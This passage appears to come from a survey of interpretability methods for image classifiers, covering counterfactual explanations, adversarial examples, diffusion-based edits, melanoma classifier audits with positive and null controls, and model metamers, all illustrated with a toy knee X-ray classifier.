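Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben suggests that training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input that gets a different prediction is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. Tables of incomes and loans have fewer features with simpler relations between them, so the same search more often yields a sensible answer.

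#### Do the two differ in kind?

Wachter and colleagues see two practical differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Attackers use distance measures that spread the change over many features, and their images tend to fall slightly outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ in meaning. According to Freiesleben, they argue that a poor distance measure makes an explanation less relevant but doesn't stop it from being one, and that attacks on physical objects show that adversarial inputs need not be impossible. A change in income explains a decision because people have a concept of income, but they have no concept for a particular pattern of pixel values. On this view, image classifiers will yield satisfactory counterfactuals only once researchers can interpret the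 features in their hidden layers.

Freiesleben rejects the equivalence with a thought experiment. Imagine a digit classifier that is never wrong. A program can still search for the nearest image that this classifier labels differently, and might turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it can't be adversarial because the classifier is right about it. He therefore defines the two differently:

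- A counterfactual to x is an input with a different prediction at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial to x is an input with a different prediction, within some chosen distance of x, that the model misclassifies.

He defends requiring the smallest distance with the example of a loan applicant who is shown an altered version of her application that succeeds. If that version also changes her gender, which the model ignores, gender will look like a cause of the refusal. A closer version would have kept her gender the same.

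Pawelczyk and colleagues compare algorithms instead of definitions. Using linear approximations of a model, they prove that Wachter's method and two standard attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, produce identical results for certain settings. DeepFool would move the knee from (0.2, 0) to exactly (0.36, 0.32). Explanations and attacks also overlap when the search is restricted to realistic inputs. One explanation method and one attack both search a generator's internal code for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Their objectives are the same if they use the same generator and input encoding and every feature is allowed to change.

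These results are compatible with Freiesleben's argument. His distinction depends on the true label, which Wachter's objective doesn't include. Solving the objective therefore doesn't show whether the result is a sensible 9 or a 3 that the classifier mislabels. Someone who knows the intended concept has to judge that.

An auditor also needs a slightly different category from Freiesleben's. Fading the tag on the healthy knee (0.2, 0.5) from 0.5 to 0.39 lowers its score from 0.2 to −0.02 and corrects the model's wrong prediction. The altered knee isn't adversarial, because the model now classifies it correctly. But the pair is a false counterfactual, because the knee is healthy in both versions, and it shows the model's reliance on the tag just as well as adding a tag to an untagged knee would.

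Invisible noise that flips a prediction is also a false counterfactual, and it proves that the model departs from the intended concept. But it fails as an explanation because it doesn't meet the third premise. Viewers can't see what changed, so they can't work out which rule the model follows.

### Training on plausible counterfactuals

Changes that people cannot see may still contain information about the classes. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images, labelling each with the wrong class that the attack had pushed it towards. The networks still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained features that are predictive of those classes.

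Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated this with counterfactuals. Their objective adds up four terms, with weights that set their relative importance:

- the squared distance from the original image
- the classifier's loss for the target class, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident of that class
- minus an estimate of how common such images are in the target class
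- the number of features that change

The last three correspond to validity, plausibility and sparsity. The researchers fine-tuned a standard image network on the altered images with their wrong labels, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. One dataset contained waterbirds and landbirds whose backgrounds usually match their class. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. The rarest combination, waterbirds on land, had only 56 training photographs.

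| Training images | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial images (two versions) | 86.1%, 86.0% | 56.6%, 61.7% |
| Counterfactuals without a plausibility term | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Overall accuracy hardly varied, but the network trained with plausible counterfactuals did much better on the worst group than the others, including the one given ordinary training. On a second dataset, with big dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors, training with plausible counterfactuals gave higher test accuracy (81.8%) than training with the other altered images (78.1% to 79.4%), but lower than ordinary training (83.1%).

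This makes it harder to separate meaningful edits from meaningless noise. Plausible counterfactuals seem to contain more of the bird and less of the background than adversarial images. However, the experiment measured what another network could extract from the changes, not what people could see in them. Sadiku and colleagues had to magnify the changes 40 times to make them visible in their illustrations.

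The original classifier's 65% accuracy on the worst group suggests that it did rely on backgrounds. If its plausible counterfactuals contain little background, they understate the flaw an auditor is looking for.

### Stepping through an invertible network

A program can also search among the features that the model computes, where a small step is more likely to correspond to a visible change. It then needs a way to turn the altered features back into an image. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used an invertible network, in which every layer can run backwards exactly, to make counterfactuals for a study of whether people can find planted biases. Their method has four steps:

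1. Run the image x through the network φ to get its features, z = φ(x).
2. Compute the score from the features with a linear classifier, f(x) = w′z + b, where w′z multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.
3. Add a multiple of the weights to the features, giving z + αw. The score changes by exactly αw′w, where w′w is the sum of the squared weights.
4. Run the network backwards to get the altered image, x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

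The program doesn't need to search, because the third step gives the α for any desired score. It also doesn't need a separate generator, which could have learned different patterns from the classifier. Sixt and colleagues showed participants rows of images made with increasingly large steps, to let them see how a picture changed as the score rose. The method only works if the classifier itself is invertible, so it can't explain an ordinary network that somebody has already trained.

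In the simplest case, the knee's only features are n and t. Then w = (1, 2) and w′w = 5, so raising the score by 0.8 takes α = 0.16. The altered knee is (0.36, 0.32), the same as with squared distance.

But the result depends on how the network represents its input. Suppose it computes the features n and 4t, with weights 1 and 0.5. The score is still n + 2t − 1 for every X-ray, so the classifier's predictions are the same. Now w′w = 1.25 and α = 0.64. The features move from (0.2, 0) to (0.84, 0.32), and dividing the second one by 4 gives the altered knee (0.84, 0.08). Its joint is badly narrowed and its tag is barely visible. The intended label has changed along with the prediction, and the doctor would have no reason to suspect the tag. The choice of features implicitly determines how distance is measured, and nobody chose that measure for its ability to expose flaws.

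### Editing with a diffusion model

Most recent methods for ordinary image classifiers use a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to remove noise from images. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, explain the basic operation. To add noise to an image x, a program computes

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α (unrelated to the step size above) falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise takes over. At α = 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. If the program adds only a moderate amount, the layout of the picture survives, while the model redraws fine details in the style of its training images.

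This helps against invisible changes, because denoising removes most faint pixel patterns. DiME, ACE and SCE all rely on it, and they also use the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to move the score fastest.

**DiME** adds noise to the image once, stopping before the image becomes pure noise. As the diffusion model removes the noise, the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target class. DiME has no mechanism to keep the changes sparse, so they can appear anywhere in the image.

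**ACE** changes the image itself, as an adversarial attack would, but adds noise to each candidate and removes it with a diffusion model before the classifier scores it. Only changes that survive this step can affect the score. ACE also penalizes the total change in pixels. At the end, it keeps only the regions that changed most, restores the original everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to smooth the seams.

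**SCE**, the method of Bender and colleagues, adds three things to ACE. It takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier, a second network trained to imitate it, so that small irregularities in the score don't trap the search. After every step, instead of only at the end, it restores the regions that didn't need to change. It also locks the changes that earlier counterfactuals made, so the next one has to flip the prediction another way. If the first counterfactual removes a person's bow tie, the second might have to remove the hat.

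Bender and colleagues tested the methods on a problem much like the knee classifier's. They added a small copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier that came to rely on it. They then measured how often each method flipped the classifier's prediction, and how many of those flips also occurred on a separately trained copy. A change that exploits a quirk of one set of weights should fail on the copy.

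| Method | Flipped the prediction | Flips that also worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% |

By this measure, most of DiME's flips were adversarial, even though a diffusion model had generated them. SCE's lead was smaller with a different type of network, where it flipped 66.5% of predictions and 63.9% of those flips carried over. On faces without the added tag, ACE did better than SCE on both measures. The test may also favour SCE, which searches using one imitation of the classifier and is then tested on another.

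An ablation on a simpler dataset, in which the background's brightness was correlated with that of a small square, shows what each part of SCE contributes. Without the smoothed copy, SCE flipped only 2% of predictions. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and fewer than half of those flips carried over. Without the locks, it still flipped 98%, but its diversity score fell from 95.5 to 7.4 out of 100.

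Other methods limit invisible changes in different ways. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes DVCE, which adds a second classifier that resists adversarial attack. When the two classifiers' gradients point in very different directions, DVCE adjusts the original classifier's gradient towards the second's. Luu and colleagues object that viewers then can't tell which classifier the picture explains. Their own method changes only the region that a heatmap marks as most important to the prediction. This keeps stray edits out of the background, but if the heatmap missed the hospital tag on an X-ray, no counterfactual could change it. In any method with a separate generator, the generator may also add changes of its own.

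The newest of these methods returns to simple arithmetic. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, introduce DiDAE, which takes its features from a large pretrained image network and changes them along one direction at a time. The directions come from a dictionary, ideally with one recognizable property for each. A linear approximation of the classifier, with score P and weights w, shows how far a feature has to move along a direction v to reach the boundary:

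δ = −P / (w′v)

With one direction for the joint and one for the tag, the healthy knee (0.2, 0) needs a step of 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 along the joint direction or 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 along the tag direction. These steps give the two single-feature flips, (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.4). DiDAE uses δ only to check whether a flip is possible. For the edit, it moves the property to its most extreme value in a set of real images, which makes the change easier to see, and a diffusion model then draws the result.

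Since DiDAE needs no gradients, it made about 48 counterfactuals a second on the dataset of squares, while SCE took nearly a minute to make each one. SCE was somewhat more reliable, producing successful, non-adversarial flips in 92% of attempts, compared with 82% for DiDAE. In the same paper, Bender and colleagues caution that good scores are necessary but not sufficient, because a meaningless edit can score well if it happens to work on both copies of a classifier. They give more weight to whether the counterfactuals help repair a flawed classifier and whether randomly chosen examples show a meaningful change in a single property.

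## Whether a generated image reports on the model or on the generator

A diffusion model keeps a counterfactual realistic by making it resemble the model's own training images, in which certain features may always occur together. Suppose a generator was trained on X-rays in which every arthritic knee has a tag. When asked to alter the healthy knee (0.2, 0), it returns (0.6, 0.6). The classifier's score rises from −0.8 to 0.8, and its prediction changes to arthritis. The doctor sees a narrowed joint, which she expects in arthritis, and attributes the new prediction to the narrowing.

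Changing one feature at a time would have corrected her. Narrowing only the joint gives (0.6, 0), which scores −0.4 and is still labelled healthy. Adding only the tag gives (0.2, 0.6), which scores 0.4, so the tag alone is enough to flip the label. The example is true to the model, which does label the generated knee arthritic, but it fails the second premise because the generator also narrowed the joint.

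### Features that change together

Real generators couple features too. Bender and colleagues discuss a classifier that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Methods that move an image along a single direction towards the other class can change hair colour and gender together, so a viewer can't tell which the classifier uses.

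The source of a strange edit is sometimes unclear. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows faces that ACE altered from young to old, in which some women acquired dark patches on the chin. The paper attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data, and treats them as an artifact to remove. But ACE follows the classifier's gradient, so the classifier may have learned to treat a dark chin as a sign of age. In that case the patches reveal a flaw in the classifier, and suppressing them would hide it from an auditor.

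Correlated training data are not the only cause. Many diffusion models draw an image from a list of attributes, and users strengthen the effect of the list with a setting called guidance, ω. At each step, the program combines two predictions of the noise to remove:

(1 − ω) × (prediction without the list) + ω × (prediction with the list)

Any ω above 1 exaggerates every listed attribute, including those that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that changing breast density in mammograms this way also added circular skin markers. Changing a patient's sex in chest X-rays made a separate classifier better at recognizing attributes that should not have changed, by 10.7 points on a standard measure. Using one ω for the attributes meant to change and another for the rest cut this increase to 0.6 points. However, this remedy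 requires the auditor to list the attributes, and an auditor may not think to include the hospital tag.

Some counterfactuals are generated without the classifier. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, compare images of healthy people with images of patients, separate what the two sets share from what is specific to each, and swap the specific part. They want images that a classifier's biases cannot affect, which is sensible for studying a disease. For the two original clinics, such a method would probably swap the joint and the tag together, and it would produce the same image whether the classifier used the joint or the tag.

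### An audit of melanoma classifiers

An imperfect generator may still be good enough to identify what a classifier uses. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* by auditing classifiers whose training target they knew.

The researchers trained a diffusion model on close-up images of skin lesions, with seven controls for the features in a checklist for diagnosing melanoma: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures. A neural network, rather than dermatologists, labeled these features. To audit a classifier, they changed one control from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise fixed, and recorded how much the classifier's score changed.

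At first, between 78.5% and 84.8% of the generator's test images fell outside the colour range that contains 99% of real images. Rahman and colleagues traced this to the random noise each image starts from, whose average colour largely determined the image's. They adjusted the noise to give each image a target colour drawn from real lesions, and the share of outliers fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The melanoma classifiers were sensitive to colour, so without this correction the audit might partly have measured the effect of the starting noise.

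A second network, trained separately on experts' labels, then measured what each knob changed. Four of the seven knobs (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures) raised their own feature more than any other knob did, but they also changed other features, which is called *cross-talk*. The pigmentation knob raised the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil by 7.2, so a classifier that responds to this knob may be responding to the veil.

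### Testing the audit on known targets

A *positive control* is a case where the right answer is known in advance, here a classifier trained to detect one of the seven features. The audit passed if the knob for that feature had the largest positive and statistically significant effect from at least three of four starting points.

Rahman and colleagues began with two controls, one for pigmentation and one for the veil. Each learned to separate the quarter of training images with the most of its feature from the quarter with the least. The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed from all four starting points, so the audit was invalid by their own rule.

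The veil control was flawed. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of 0.5 or more, so the top and bottom quarters differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. A classifier trained to separate them would mostly learn the vascular difference, and the vascular knob moved its score by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil knob. The audit may have described this classifier correctly and failed because the researchers were wrong about what it had learned.

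For the next controls, the researchers paired images with the same melanoma diagnosis that differed in the target feature but were as similar as possible in the other six. Within pairs, the target feature differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations on average and no other feature by more than 0.158. They trained four classifiers for each of the four features whose knobs worked best.

All 16 controls passed, but the network that labelled their training images had also labelled the generator's. If it mislabelled hair as blood vessels, for example, the knob and the control could agree because both had learned the same error. Rahman and colleagues built further controls with labels from the second network. All 12 of these, which covered three features, passed. Regression structures yielded only 37 training pairs, below the minimum of 50, so the researchers counted that feature as not passed.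 The two networks had learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they could still share some errors.

The researchers also tried two alternatives. The first used *concept activation vectors*, which are directions in a classifier's internal space that separate images with a feature from random images. This method checks whether moving in that direction raises the classifier's score. The second was a linear model that predicts a classifier's score on real images from their measured features.

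| Method | Controls with the first network's labels | Controls with the second network's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with generated images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Concept activation vectors, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| Concept activation vectors, standard software | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Linear model on real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

The researchers' version of concept activation vectors passed the flawed veil control because its example images came from the same misleading labels. The linear model's 12 successes on controls defined by measurements are also circular, since it used those same measurements to predict the scores. Its 16 other successes are less impressive than they look, because matching removes most of the correlation between features, and that correlation is the main thing that misleads a linear model.

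The audit and the linear model gave different results for the actual melanoma classifiers, where features do occur together. On real images, vascular structures were the strongest predictor of the score, but turning the vascular knob hardly changed it. A follow-up analysis suggested that the knob's extra blood vessels did raise the score, by 0.40 to 1.25, while its side effects on other features lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. Cross-talk can therefore make a feature that a classifier uses look unimportant, as well as make one that it doesn't use look important.

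### What classifiers trained on shuffled labels showed

A *null control* is a case where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many regions at once. The 2025 paper lists several methods that produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, and recommends comparing every result with what the same method finds in a randomized network.

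Rahman and colleagues used classifiers they had trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. One classifier's scores barely varied on any images, real or generated. Its largest response was only 0.023 times the typical figure for melanoma classifiers, well below the limit of 0.25, which seemed to show that the audit was safe. Relative to the variation in its scores, however, the ratio was 0.47, which is above 0.25.

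They then trained 17 more, which revealed two kinds of false alarm. Across all 18, 13% of the combinations of knob and starting point showed a positive effect in the significance test. Four of the 18 would also have passed as positive controls for pigmentation, and one for pigment network. The significance test treats each generated sequence of images as separate evidence, although they all come from one classifier. A network trained on meaningless labels still responds to images in some way, and a consistent response counts as significant even if it has nothing to do with melanoma.

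A better measure took the effect of the target knob, subtracted the largest effect of any other knob, and divided by the spread of the classifier's scores. It separated every shuffled-label classifier from all the matched controls for pigment network and vascular structures, and from seven of the eight for pigmentation. The controls for regression structures had margins close to zero, so their earlier success was weak evidence.

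One finding about real melanoma classifiers holds up fairly well. The pigmentation knob raised the score of all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset and all six trained on another. The researchers compared six of the 15 with the shuffled-label classifiers, and the six had an average response about four times as large, after adjusting for the spread of scores. The veil seemed to account for only 3% to 18% of the effect, but most of the variation in the classifiers' responses remained unexplained. Also, with only 18 null classifiers, even a result larger than all of them has an estimated probability of 1/19, or about 5.3%, of arising by chance.

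### Unstable and manipulated counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can mislead even without a generator, because the search may stop at a quirk of the classifier. Suppose training had left a small region around (0.1, 0.1) where the knee model predicts arthritis. The search from (0.2, 0) would stop there, at a squared distance of 0.02 instead of 0.128. The doctor would see a knee with a healthier joint and a faint tag, and might conclude that the model treats healthier joints as arthritic.

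Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual *unjustified*. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the prediction changing along the way. In their tests on data with few features, 29% to 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. Where these were common, three search methods returned a justified one 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the method and the data. Restricting the search to realistic images may not help, because classifiers have such irregularities among realistic images too, as Bender and colleagues point out.

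A justified counterfactual can still be false. The point (0.2, 0.4) is an example, because the model predicts arthritis everywhere on the straight line from there to the training knee (0.6, 0.5). This is useful to an auditor, because checking for justification filters out counterfactuals that lie in accidental pockets but keeps those that show the model's reliance on the tag, which it learned from its data.

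A model's maker can also create misleading counterfactuals on purpose. Many search methods improve a candidate step by step until no small change helps, so a slightly different starting point can lead to a different counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to exploit this. For one network, which predicted violent crime in US communities, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for others, so an auditor would have seen equal treatment. After a small, fixed shift to the other communities' data, the same search found a favourable prediction at a distance of only 1.8. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, almost the same as the 81.2% of a network trained without this manipulation.

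Slack and colleagues managed this with four search methods and two datasets, though the distance usually fell by a factor of two to five rather than 20. All the data were tabular, and the attack assumes that the maker knows which search method the auditor will use. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.2. The knee classifier is less vulnerable to this attack because its search has only one solution.

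Even honest retraining can invalidate a counterfactual. If the tag's weight fell from 2 to 1.8, (0.2, 0.4) would score −0.08 and the model would label it healthy again. *RobustX* (2025) cites a survey that found about 40 methods for this and other kinds of robustness. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) let the user set the fraction of plausible models that must agree on the new prediction. An auditor has to be careful with this, because requiring agreement from other models could hide a flaw that only the deployed model has.

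Consistent results are only limited evidence that a generated image reflects the model rather than the generator. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports that running a method 15 times per image, each time with a different example of the target class, gave results several times more alike than ordinary members of that class. But a generator that always adds a tag when it narrows a joint would also produce very consistent images.

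### Editing without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generator explains one black box with another. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern about outside encoders, which convert images into features and may not match the classifier's own. Kelly and colleagues use only the classifier and a collection of existing images:

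1. Take an image that the classifier labels healthy and find the most similar image that it labels diseased.
2. In the diseased image, find a minimal set of pixels that keeps the prediction when everything else is covered.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy image and move its pixels step by step towards the values found in step 2.
4. Stop when the prediction flips. If it doesn't, try a larger rectangle.

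This should work well on the knee classifier. In the arthritic training knee (0.6, 0.5), covering the joint (n = 0) leaves a score of 0, which still counts as arthritis, while covering the tag lowers the score to −0.4. Of the two, only the tag's pixels are sufficient for the arthritis label. To flip the healthy knee's label, the program would brighten the corner of the image until it reached (0.2, 0.4). A search restricted to realistic X-rays would reject that change.

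Kelly and colleagues tested the method on brain scans and images of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled healthy. Under a tight limit on how much an image could change, their better version flipped the labels of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, more than the GAN and diffusion methods did. Under looser limits, the generators flipped more skin images, but some of the results showed an entirely different lesion. The GAN's counterfactuals resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one edit that worked on nearly every image.

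The drawback is that a smoothed patch of altered pixels may not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because an audit is about the classifier and not the disease. That is a reasonable defence of the first premise, but the lack of realism makes the fourth harder to meet. A doctor can see that a grey patch is not a tumour and that the classifier is wrong, but she may not know which natural feature the patch resembles or which real scans would cause the same error. The method also needs a varied collection of diseased images, and the researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find its pictures useful.

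### Checks for an audit

An auditor could test a generator on control classifiers whose targets are known. Suppose the generator's "joint" knob changes narrowing and tag, (n, t), from (0.2, 0) to (0.6, 0.6). One control detects narrowing, with score n − 0.5, and another detects tags, with score t − 0.5. The first score rises from −0.3 to 0.1 and the second from −0.5 to 0.1. Both predictions flip, so the auditor knows before examining the real model that this knob can't distinguish the two rules. Training such controls requires some healthy knees with tags and some arthritic knees without them. These are harder to find the more closely the tag correlates with the disease.

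Controls can also show how large a response should be. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays where 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. They then used a diffusion model to add or remove pacemakers in test images. The classifiers' predicted probabilities changed by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12, respectively. As expected, the change was larger when more of the patients with the condition had pacemakers in the training data. But it was still 0.12 for the classifier trained on balanced data, so a change of that size in another classifier would not show that it relied on pacemakers. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator might also alter signs of disease.

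Several null classifiers, which are networks trained on shuffled labels, show how strongly a classifier responds when it has learned nothing about the disease. Comparisons between networks should measure each one's response relative to the spread of its scores.

A separate evaluator, either a network or a person, should measure what changed in each generated image. For the knee, it would find that the joint had narrowed by 0.4 and the tag had become more opaque by 0.6. An evaluator can only measure features that somebody has thought of, so it helps to include experts who can describe changes in their own words, as an earlier audit of dermatology classifiers did.

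Rahman and colleagues wrote each pass mark into their code before the run that tested it, and reported the first audit as a failure when the veil control missed its mark. If they hadn't set the marks in advance, they could easily have dropped the veil and published the pigmentation result. But they designed the matched controls after seeing the failure, and they had already seen the data when they chose the margin that best exposed false alarms. Another team would need to set that margin before its audit begins.

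## Metamers: different inputs with the same internal response

Counterfactuals cannot expose excessive invariance, because showing it requires two inputs that the model treats alike. One way to get such a pair is to take an input and look for a *metamer* of it, a physically different input that produces the same response at a chosen stage of the system.

The term comes from research on colour vision. Light contains many wavelengths, but the eye measures colour with only three kinds of sensor, so two different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they produce the same response in each kind. A screen can therefore show yellow by mixing red and green light. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) recount in *MAME* that researchers discovered the three kinds of sensor by using pairs that people could not tell apart to infer what the eye measures. The same reasoning applies to a neural network,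 whose internal responses a program can also read directly.

In the knee classifier, (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.3) both score −0.2, so the model labels both healthy. By the intended rule, the first knee is clearly arthritic and the second is healthy. The pair also shows that the model counts the tag twice as much as the joint, since a tag of 0.3 makes up for a joint that is 0.6 less narrowed. The doctor could not have learned this from the synthesized prototype (1, 1).

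### Why later stages stay matched

A network computes its answer in stages, and each stage normally receives only the output of the one before. The knee classifier can be split into three:

| Stage | What it outputs for (0.8, 0) | Metamers of (0.8, 0) at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | n = 0.8, t = 0 | the same joint and tag at any exposure b |
| Score | −0.2 | every knee with n + 2t = 0.8 |
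| Label | healthy | every knee with n + 2t < 1 |

If two inputs match at one stage, they match at every later stage, because the later stages perform the same calculations on the same numbers. The set of metamers can therefore grow from stage to stage but never shrink. In networks with connections that skip stages, the later stages stay matched only if the match is made at a point where all the branches have rejoined.

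The metamers at the measurement stage are harmless, since a doctor would also ignore differences in exposure. At the score stage, the metamers also include images of healthy knees.

### Generating a metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks that recognize objects or spoken words. Their procedure has five steps:

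1. Run a natural image through the network and record its activations A, the numbers that the chosen stage outputs.
2. Start a second image as random noise and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, and change the pixels to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the largest permitted step after every 3,000.
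5. Discard the result unless it passes two checks. By three different measures, the activations must match better than chance, judged against 1,000,000 random pairs from the training data. The network must also give the metamer the same label as the original.

Suppose a program searches for a metamer of (0.8, 0) at the score stage, starting from (0.1, 0.1), which scores −0.7. The score rises fastest in the direction (1, 2), so the search moves that way and stops at (0.2, 0.3), a healthy knee. If it had started from (0.7, 0.1), it would have stopped at (0.68, 0.06), another arthritic knee, and the doctor would have learned nothing. An auditor therefore needs to try several starting points. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

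Exposure has no effect on the score, so the search leaves it at its random starting value. Likewise, in a large network, anything in the input that doesn't affect the chosen stage stays as noise.

### Moving along an isosurface

An invertible network makes the search unnecessary. In the network that Sixt and colleagues built, adding a multiple of the weights w to the features z gave a counterfactual. Adding a vector v at right angles to the weights, so that w′v = 0, leaves the score w′z + b unchanged:

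w′(z + v) + b = w′z + b

Running the network backwards from z + v then gives a metamer. For the knee, w = (1, 2). The vector (−2, 1) is at right angles to w because 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. Adding 0.3 × (−2, 1) to (0.8, 0) gives (0.2, 0.3).

An *isosurface* is the set of all inputs with the same score. The decision boundary is the isosurface where the score equals the threshold. An alterfactual is an input moved as far as possible along an isosurface by changing only features that don't affect the score. Isosurfaces are flat in the space of features but generally curved in the space of images, because the network's inverse is not linear.

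Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for the number of independent directions in which an input can change slightly without changing the response:

d − r

Here d is the number of input features and r is the number of independent directions in which a small change affects the response. For the knee, d = 3 and r = 1, and the two free directions are changing the exposure and trading joint for tag. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a network that reduces it to 1,000 class scores leaves at least 149,528 directions free. Most of these have to be harmless, because a good classifier ignores many differences between images. The count alone therefore does not show how much the learned concept differs from the intended one.

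Xu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which classify items in a network by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. They matched a graph's activations while changing either its features or its links, and found extreme invariance in several classic designs. Changes to architecture and training only partly reduced it. People can't read these features as they would an image, so the researchers used numerical measures of how similar each metamer was to the original. But a graph can be very dissimilar by such a measure and still have the same correct labels, which limits what the experiments can establish.

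### Swapping what a classifier ignores

People can judge whether a label fits a photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network whose output contains as many numbers as the input photograph. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest are not used for classification. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. Each resulting picture looked like the photograph that supplied the unused numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the photograph that supplied the scores.

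The classifier was about as accurate as two widely used networks, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with their 28.7% and 30.4%. The failure does not require invertibility, because the researchers also found it when they matched class scores by gradient descent in an ordinary network.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace excessive invariance to the usual training objective, which rewards class scores that predict the label but does not require the network to use all the evidence about the class. In the two original clinics, the tag alone separates arthritic from healthy knees, so a model could ignore the joint and still classify them correctly. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make that impossible. Any evidence about the class must then go into the scores. This would make the knee classifier's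 scores depend on the joint, but would not stop them from also depending on the tag.

### What people recognize

Feather and colleagues asked people to classify metamers, to test whether they still recognized the original category. They used classification rather than asking whether a metamer looked identical to the original, because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to the task. If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognize a dog, its metamers of a dog should still look like dogs to people.

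The visual experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, and metamers made from several stages of ten networks. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Twenty-two people did the experiment with five standard networks, and 21 did the one with five networks trained on larger datasets. Participants recognized metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell from stage to stage in all ten networks and came close to chance (one in 16) at the latest stages. The networks classified these late-stage metamers as reliably as the original photographs. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, and the participants' wrong answers showed no consistent pattern.

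The result was the same for speech. Twenty people heard two-second clips and tried to identify the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. For both auditory networks, metamers from late stages sounded like noise, and few listeners recognized the words.

By the late stages, the networks no longer represent much of what people use to recognize an image. The noise at the start of the search can't by itself explain why late-stage metamers are unrecognizable, because early-stage metamers start from the same kind of noise and end up recognizable. Matching an early stage forces the relevant detail back into the image.

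Feather and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Labels.** Four networks that had learned from unlabelled images produced late-stage metamers that were just as hard to recognize.
- **Texture.** Image networks tend to rely on texture more than people do. Training that made two networks rely more on shape did not help.
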